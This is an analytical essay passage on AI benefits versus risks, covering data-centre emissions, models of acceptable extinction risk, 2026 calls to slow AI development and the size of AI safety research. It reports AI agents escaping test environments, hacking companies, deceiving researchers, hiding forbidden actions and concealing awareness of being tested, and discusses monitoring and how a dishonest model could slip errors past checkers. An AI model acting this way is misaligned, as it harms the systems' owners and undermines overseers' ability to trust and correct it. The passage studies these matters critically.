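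The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use more than twice as much by 2030. Google reported that its emissions in 2024 were 51% higher than in 2019, although it had planned to halve them by 2030. Microsoft, which had promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, reported that its emissions had risen by about 23% since 2020. Both companies bought a lot of clean power, and Google's emissions from data-centre energy fell in 2024 even though its data centres used 27% more electricity. Much of the remaining increase in emissions came from suppliers, including makers of chips and building materials.

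Schmidt's bet looks better when one compares these emissions with those AI might prevent. The agency put emissions from data centres' electricity at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising by 2035 to 300 million in its central case and 500 million in its fast-growth case. It also estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, such as those that make factories, buildings and transport more efficient, could cut energy emissions by about 5% in 2035. That saving would be about three times the emissions of all data centres in the fast-growth case. Nicholas Stern and colleagues gave a higher estimate in *Green and intelligent* (2025), with savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from power, transport and food.

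These are estimates of what could happen, and the emissions are much more certain than the savings. The International Energy Agency saw no sign that companies were adopting the applications widely enough to achieve the 5%. Stern's figures depend on AI helping to persuade people to buy electric cars and eat less meat, which they may not want to do. People may also use more energy when using it costs less, and oil companies use AI to find and extract more oil.

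The greater danger is that governments would relax their other efforts while they waited. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from energy. If governments expected AI to solve the problem and so made each year's cut smaller by 1% of that total, annual emissions after ten years would be 3.8 billion tonnes higher than otherwise, more than seven times what the agency expects from data centres in its fast-growth case. Carbon dioxide also stays in the air for centuries, so an invention in 2040 would not undo the warming from the years of waiting unless it could remove the gas cheaply.

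There is little evidence that any government has done this. Many have missed their climate targets, but they were missing them long before anyone gave AI as a reason. Schmidt's statement is better evidence of how one influential investor thinks than of how the promise of AI has affected climate policy.

He also presented a choice that companies and governments do not have to make. The savings that the International Energy Agency describes come from existing AI, so they do not depend on AGI. Requiring data centres to pay for new clean power would raise the cost of AI somewhat without stopping it. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

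## How much risk do people accept for the sake of advanced AI?

Eric Schmidt was willing to accept higher emissions for the sake of AI. Other supporters are willing to accept some chance that a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people in nearly every field, will escape human control and kill everyone. They mainly argue that people are already dying of causes that AI could remove, so delay would also lead to deaths.

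The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and Fortune (2023) quotes him calling deaths that the unbuilt AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples, which TechRadar reprints, include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, though driverless cars can prevent crashes without superintelligence. Andreessen also counted only the lives that AI would save, so his argument would justify building it at any level of danger.

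### A dangerous operation

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the argument much more carefully. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them. Critics often compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during the operation but will soon die without it.

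He roughly estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, average remaining life would rise to about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, the average becomes (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%.

This limit depends heavily on the assumption that survivors would live extremely long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. It also depends on averaging lifespans, so by the same calculation, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people would be acceptable if the rest lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and he accounts for this caution in a later version of the model.

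He also counts only people already alive, so the calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations. He does not recommend a 97% gamble. His first model compares launching immediately with never launching, and leaves out the option of launching later, after making the technology safer.

### More money or more years

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for economic growth. In his simplest example, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society decides how many years to use it, then switches it off and keeps the higher income.

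Jones considers a case in which each year of AI raises people's income by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing them. Another year is worthwhile if they value the extra income more than avoiding that risk. Jones assumes that they initially value a year of life at six times a year's income. They should stop when the ratio reaches ten, because avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth as much to them as 10% more income.

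The ratio rises as people become richer, because more money matters less to them while death would cost them more. How fast it rises depends on the utility function, the formula that converts income into well-being. Economists commonly use both of these:

| How income affects well-being | Years of AI | Income multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of income adds the same amount (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
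| Each doubling adds half as much as the one before | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |

The technology is the same in both rows, so people who agree completely about what AI can do and how dangerous it is could still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three or a one-in-25 chance of extinction.

A promise of longer life can justify more risk than a promise of wealth, because extra income adds little to years that are already good. With the second utility function and Jones's starting ratio, a year of life is worth 6 units of well-being today and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become, so even unlimited income would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Doubling everyone's remaining lifespan with no extra income would justify a risk of up to 50% if later years count as much as earlier ones.

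Jones's model omits an important possibility, that society could make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. His original table of the best pauses contained a coding error, and the corrected results favor pausing in some cases where the original results did not.

### Launching now or later

The break-even formula for reactors compared a gamble with doing nothing. Suppose instead that people can launch AI now, with a probability *p*₀ of disaster, or wait until the probability has fallen to *p*₁. Waiting loses a fraction *c* of the gain *G*, and a disaster causes a loss *L*.

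Launching now is worth (1 − *p*₀)*G* − *p*₀*L* on average, and waiting is worth (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *c*)*G* − *p*₁*L*. Waiting is therefore better when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁)(*G* + *L*) > *c*(1 − *p*₁)*G*.

Suppose that waiting would cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 8%. If the loss from a disaster is nine times as large as the gain from the technology, people should wait even if they give up as much as 22% of the gain. If the loss and gain are equal, they should give up no more than 4.3%. As the gain grows relative to the loss, this limit falls towards 2.2%. A larger gain weakens the case for waiting, but only up to a point, because a disaster would destroy that gain too.

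How long people should wait then depends mostly on how quickly the gain shrinks. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of other galaxies by more than ten million years. Every second of delay loses a vast number of potential lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a tiny part of the lives that settlement would make possible.

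If only people now alive count, delay shrinks the gain much faster, because some of them die while they wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so it would take a delay of almost three years to lose 2.2% of the gain. For a future lasting a billion years, it would take a delay of 22 million years to lose the same share. Both gains are immense, but the acceptable delay is more than seven million times longer in the second case.

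Bostrom's 2026 paper, which takes the view of people now alive, also works out how long to wait if safety research cuts the risk by a constant percentage each year. His formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 20% or 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
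| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Even if life after superintelligence were 1,000 or 10,000 times better, the best date would change surprisingly little, for the same reason that a huge *G* has little effect in the formula above.

A 19% chance of killing everyone is still a lot to accept. Much of it comes from Bostrom's assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, which he gets by dividing one by the 40 years the average person has left. The real death rate is less than a third of that, because most people die near the end of those 40 years. Using the real rate, and letting it rise slightly as today's population ages, lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to about ten years and lowers the risk at launch to about 7%.

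Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that point and pausing briefly before wide use, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could become permanent, or could move the work to less careful countries or secret military programmes. These are serious objections to some pauses, but they apply much less to a company that delays its own model for a few months while it is ahead.

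### What developers say about the danger

Some people who build AI estimate its danger at levels that would be shocking for a nuclear reactor. Dario Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

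By the break-even formula, a 25% chance of disaster would be worth accepting if the benefit of success were at least a third as large as the harm from a disaster. Amodei defends his company on different grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that the probability of disaster is not fixed and that careful training, testing and regulation can make it very small. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On this view, how far and how cheaply people can reduce the risk matters much more than how large a risk the benefits justify.

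His other reasons for continuing are the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. A developer who expects others to build AI anyway may think that stopping would give up the benefits without avoiding the risk. The decision to continue is therefore poor evidence of how much risk a developer would accept if everyone could stop together.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

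Several leading developers asked for more time in 2026. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic believed the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The day before Anthropic published that view, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should ultimately make the rules, not private companies acting alone.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the company had paused training and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

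A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, almost a quarter of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Senior executives signed too, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They sought this support because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

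In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved as OpenAI's agents had. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet.

He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so researchers could not have learned much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal, and that an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk. This matches the waiting formula, in which a delay is worthwhile only if the risk falls in the meantime. But people could always use the same reasoning to put off a pause until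 researchers have a more capable model to study, and that model may be more dangerous too.

OpenAI had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

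This is good evidence that OpenAI would not accept every risk for a more capable model. It is weaker evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for safety, because customers would not want a model that ignored their instructions either, and OpenAI had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November.

Outsiders have trouble judging such decisions because the companies hold most of the evidence. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators, from a group such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. If the evaluators are free to publish their findings, a company will have more trouble withholding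 a frightening estimate the way the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its reactor accident figures.

### Fourteen days

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators the same access as employees. They would also have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one, and he suggests 60 to 90 days. Governments would help set the overall pace. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

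In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's offer is like slowing down to 85. For the sake of argument, he assumes AI will reach a critical level of ability after six more generations of models.

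Six waits of 14 days add up to less than three months. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. His proposed law therefore roughly matches his own account of the danger, but Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait falls far short of it. Both totals are probably too high, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait.

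Bostrom's concern for people now alive gives little reason to oppose even the longer delay of 18 months. At the present death rate, waiting that long would lose about 1.1% of the gain. If the risk is 25%, the delay is worth it if it cuts the risk by 0.9 percentage points. Someone who thinks safety researchers could achieve that reduction in the time available should support waiting, even if the promised benefits are almost unlimited.

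By early December, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. In September he had argued that companies should slow down on their own if they were worried, and that product liability, rather than a system of official approval, should discipline them (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

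Large companies can afford audits more easily than new ones, so the objection about regulatory capture has some merit. But liability is a poor substitute for audits when the risks are most serious. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, as reactor builders understood in 1957, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

Sacks also thinks the danger is exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His dispute with Amodei is therefore mainly about how likely a disaster is and who should prevent it. Sacks opposes the proposed rules, but he does not argue that AI's benefits justify a large chance of disaster. The reactor manufacturers of the 1960s also thought the danger was small, and they resisted safety research without making that argument either.

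### What the public would accept

Most Americans seem to want much more caution than developers have shown. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

The institute had an interest in the result, and its poll did not ask people to weigh a specific benefit against a specific probability of disaster. Someone who wants AI "proven safe" might still accept a one-in-a-million, or even a one-in-a-thousand, risk of disaster for a cancer cure. The poll is therefore better evidence of the direction of public opinion than of how much risk people would accept.

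The public may accept less risk than the people who build AI partly because it expects less benefit. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. People who expect a smaller gain should accept a smaller risk, even if they agree with the experts about the danger. They may also doubt that the gain will reach them.

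Using AI doesn't show that a person accepts its most serious risks. Someone who gave up chatbots would lose their benefits but barely reduce their own chance of dying in an AI disaster. Accident records had the same weakness as a measure of the risks people accepted from older technologies.

People's interests differ too. Suppose a five-year delay would make a launch safer. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying each year has about a 41% chance of dying before the launch. For a child with a yearly chance of one in 5,000, the figure is about 0.1%. Bostrom concludes that old, ill or poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people, and he considers giving extra weight to the worst off.

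However, self-interest alone does not determine what people want. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most people, but in an earlier essay he called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Older people may also care more about their grandchildren's chances than their own.

Company executives now make most of these decisions. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that they should not, however sincere they are. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws nevertheless urged the companies to coordinate a slower pace themselves, in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The lawmakers thought little else was likely to prevent a catastrophe.

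Elected governments could set a limit on risk with more authority than company executives. But U.S. lawmakers would be deciding the risk for billions of people who cannot vote in the United States, much as the Atomic Energy Commission decided what fallout was acceptable for people downwind of its nuclear tests. An international agreement would represent more of those people, though few governments have asked their citizens how much risk they would accept.

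## Is AI safety work neglected, and does the promise help or hurt it?

A delay makes advanced AI safer only if somebody uses the time for safety work. People could fairly call that work neglected if developers and funders gave it a small share of their resources, if it grew more slowly than models' abilities, or if companies released models with known safety problems. A field can be neglected by one of these measures but not by another, as reactor safety research was in the mid-1960s, when its budget was growing but its main questions about emergency cooling were still unanswered.

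### Papers, people and grants

The broadest count of safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 through 2024 with an author at an American organization. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Articles from China numbered 6,772 and grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for American ones. ETO earlier estimated that safety made up about 2% of all AI research from 2017 to 2022. The newer count leaves out articles in Chinese and other languages and probably misses work that companies post only on their own websites.

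Safety research's share of papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences has grown quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at these conferences from 2019 through 2026, based on its title and abstract. The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Safety papers have grown much faster than AI research as a whole, in the same years that promises about AGI became far more common. If these promises only drew resources away from safety work, safety's share of papers should have fallen. Some of the rise may be relabelling, because researchers have more reason to mention safety in an abstract than they did in 2019. Paper counts also give a weekend's analysis the same weight as an experiment on a company's largest model.

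Few people specialize in AI safety. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, some 600 of them on technical problems. He had to guess the size of some company teams.

Grants are small too. Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. The British government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the body that became its AI Security Institute. By comparison, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company spends $40 million in about nine hours. This comparison overstates the neglect, because the grants mostly pay people outside the companies and part of Anthropic's own spending goes to safety.

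Political committees that support AI safety had also become a major source of campaign money by October 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Leading the Future, a committee opposed to AI regulation that had started with more than $100 million, received no new donations in the previous quarter. The pro-safety committees' money might help pass safety laws, but it doesn't pay for research.

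### What the companies spend

Only a few companies can run experiments on the most capable models, so how they use their computing power matters more than most grants. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes how the company tracks that use. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

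The figure covers a single week at one company. It leaves out the computing power that serves customers. It also leaves out salaries, which may be a larger part of the cost of safety research than of training a model. The figure also depends on what Anthropic calls safety. Junghwan Park points out in a Korean summary (2026) that outsiders could check the number only if the company published its definitions and let someone else reclassify a random sample of the work.

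Safety work is hard to separate from capability research. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something harmful and also makes it a better product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to define exactly. For a law that limits capability research, they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as safety. A company that voluntarily reports the share of its work devoted to safety has the opposite incentive, to count ambiguous work as safety.

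Nobody knows what share of resources should go to AI safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, if development at full speed has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance to 14%. If the chance starts at 75%, the same policy cuts it to 51%. Taking computing power from capability research as well improves the result by at most one percentage point.

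The model assumes that safety research reduces the danger, so it isn't evidence for that claim. But if the assumption is roughly right, a company that wanted to do much more safety research could start by serving its customers a little less, without slowing its capability research.

Growth also complicates the comparison. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year. If research gets a constant share of that spending, and safety a constant 6% of research, the safety teams' computing budget will grow at the same rate. They would still fall behind if each new generation of models were more than four times as hard to make safe as the last, and nobody can measure that difficulty.

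### Known faults and poor grades

Anthropic's Claude models are an example of a safety problem left unsolved at release. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' usual safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes these incidents, and another during British government testing, partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in the safety reports it publishes with its models.

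Publishing a fault lets customers and regulators judge the risk for themselves, and is much better than hiding it, as the AEC tried to do with its failed cooling tests. But describing the faults did not fix them, and Anthropic kept releasing models that had them.

In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine AI developers on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They used published documents and a survey of the companies. In the index, "existential safety" covers efforts to prevent AI from causing extinction or a similar catastrophe.

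| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | F | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The index measures openness as well as safety. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information and only four concern existential safety, so a company that did excellent work in secret would get a poor grade. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules. But the index's most serious finding, which doesn't depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios observes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)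 that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

By these measures, the field is growing quickly but is still small beside capability research. Several leading developers have put the chance of a very bad outcome at 10% or more. Given those estimates, 6% of research computing seems low for safety work.

### OpenAI's promised fifth

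The best-known attempt to guarantee safety research a share of computing power failed within a year. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

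The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, though many people remember it as a fifth of all the company's computing power. OpenAI's spending on computing has since roughly tripled each year, according to You. After three years of that growth, a fifth of what it spent in 2023 would be less than 1% of its annual spending on computing.

People who spoke to Fortune in 2024 said that the team did not get even that much, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

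Leike's complaint supports the view that safety research loses out when it competes with capability research for the same chips. It is weaker evidence that the promise of AGI was to blame, because Leike blamed products, which earn money whether or not they lead to AGI. The promise was also the reason his team existed, since nobody would set aside a fifth of a company's computing power to control a superintelligence unless they expected one.

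OpenAI now devotes substantial resources to a different kind of safety work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that after OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. The company also introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work.

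The system also takes about 20%, but of the computing power used by the work it monitors. If that work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would take about 2%. Monitoring can catch today's models misbehaving, whereas the 2023 team was supposed to work out how to train a much more capable model that people could trust.

### Asking AI to make AI safe

The Superalignment team did not expect to solve the problem by itself. Like I. J. Good, OpenAI hoped that a machine would tell people how to control superintelligence, but it planned to ask a weaker machine first. The plan had roughly five steps:

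1. Build a model about as good at alignment research (the study of how to make AI do what people intend) as a human researcher.
2. Train it with help from other AI systems, which would point out mistakes that people might miss, and study whether its good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.
3. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of it in the model's internal activity.
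4. Train some models to misbehave on purpose, and see whether the search catches them.
5. Run many copies of the model to work out how to align a stronger one, which can then help with the next.

Critics think it is reckless to rely on AI to solve the safety problem it causes, and the plan does give companies an excuse to put off hard questions. Its defenders reply that the roughly 1,100 people working on AI safety are very few for a problem this large. Once one model can do useful alignment research, a company can run thousands of copies of it day and night.

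Adding workers does not speed up research proportionally, however, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is labour and *C* is computing power for research. If safety research follows the same formula, ten times as much labour makes it about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast. Doubling safety's computing power, for example from 6% to 12% of the research total, would make it another 37% faster.

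The same workers can also speed up capability research. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, safety researchers will learn ten times as much each year, but stronger models will also arrive ten times sooner. The plan helps safety research catch up only if companies use the new labour mainly for safety, or slow capability research once they have it. The proposals for a pause are therefore very important to the plan, though its supporters often present it as a way to keep moving quickly.

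AI is already doing some safety research well. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of having an internal method that could find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own result, but the work is easy to check because a prompt either gets past the safeguard or doesn't.

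It is harder to check a claim that a model will stay honest once it is much more capable, because people can't test that directly before building the stronger model. Until then, they have to judge the argument for the claim. If an AI wrote that argument, it might contain a subtle error that human readers miss, either because an honest model made a mistake or because a dishonest model put the error there deliberately and had good reason to hide it.

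Supporters of the plan answer that nobody has to trust the first AI researcher completely. People can often check work they could not have produced themselves, and they can compare the answers of several models. They can also start with models too weak to deceive anyone for long. These are good answers for the early steps. They depend on a period when models are capable enough to help but cannot yet deceive their checkers, and that period may be short.

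Errors could also build up along the chain. Suppose each generation of AI has a 95% chance of making its successor safe. After ten generations, the chance that every step worked is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A later generation might repair an earlier mistake, so the chance of ending up with a safe system could be higher. But if an early model were dishonest, its successors might inherit the dishonesty and help conceal it.

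Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is already handing a growing share of AI development to AI. By Park's account, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, though it did none of that work entirely by itself. About 30,000 agents were active at once on one internal platform. Monitoring software checked all their actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

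The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave very well or that the monitors miss misbehaviour. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch misbehaviour planted on purpose, which is the fourth step of OpenAI's plan.

### Interpretability with an 18-month horizon

People could check an AI's work better if they could see how it reached its conclusions. Interpretability researchers try to work this out from the activity inside the AI's neural network. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that it had moved most of its effort to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

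*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning will see less of it. A full account of how the networks work had also proved very difficult to get.

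One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly trained one model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction will be poor.

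Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that its descriptions are true, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. Lindsey's team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the team giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems that stand directly in the way of AGI "going well". The team's reasoning starts from the expectation that AGI is coming. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what present models have already done, so the change at Anthropic may be more a response to events than to any forecast.

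Both teams may be right. A ten-year study of neural networks could finish too late for the models it was meant to make safe, as the AEC's main cooling test did for dozens of reactors. But short deadlines discourage slow research, which might be what people need most if the plan to use AI for safety research depends on their being able to check a very capable model. A few university groups could continue the slow research, but with less access to the largest models.

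### A field founded by believers

The idea that AI will transform everything has also been the main source of concern about its dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He soon concluded that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to making one safe. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider audience in 2014.

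Several founders of the leading companies shared the worry. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was the greatest risk of the century. In February 2015, a few months before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei led safety research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, which paid for 37 research projects.

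In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that the ideas researchers at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, were investigating around 2019 were summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." An AGI enthusiast would accept the first three, so only the last separates someone who funds safety research from someone who wants to build AGI as fast as possible. Someone who expected AI to be no more powerful than ordinary software would have had no reason to fund either.

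The field's history makes it hard to say that the promise simply hurts safety work. Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might pursue the wrong goals, but no field formed to study the problem until forty years later, when people who took the most extravagant hopes for AI seriously founded one.

People concerned about AI safety also helped create the danger. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first large investors, through the Singularity Institute's conference. Dario Amodei, a safety researcher, later led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and their success persuaded competitors to build their own models. Without the belief in AGI, people might have done less safety research, but they might also have built fewer systems that needed it.

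Most AI safety researchers today probably did not enter the field because of Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Carnegie Mellon University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published the most articles in ETO's count, which is broad enough to cover much ordinary work on making AI reliable. A bank that uses AI to approve loans needs it to work properly, whatever its managers think about superintelligence. The believers started research on how to control very capable AI, but practical needs explain much of the field's growth since then.

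### Present and future harms

Some critics object that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is harming now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers made this argument in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. Police had already arrested innocent people because of faulty face recognition, and employers were using software that discriminated against some applicants. The critics also argue that stories about superintelligence advertise AI companies' products by making them seem powerful enough to end the world.

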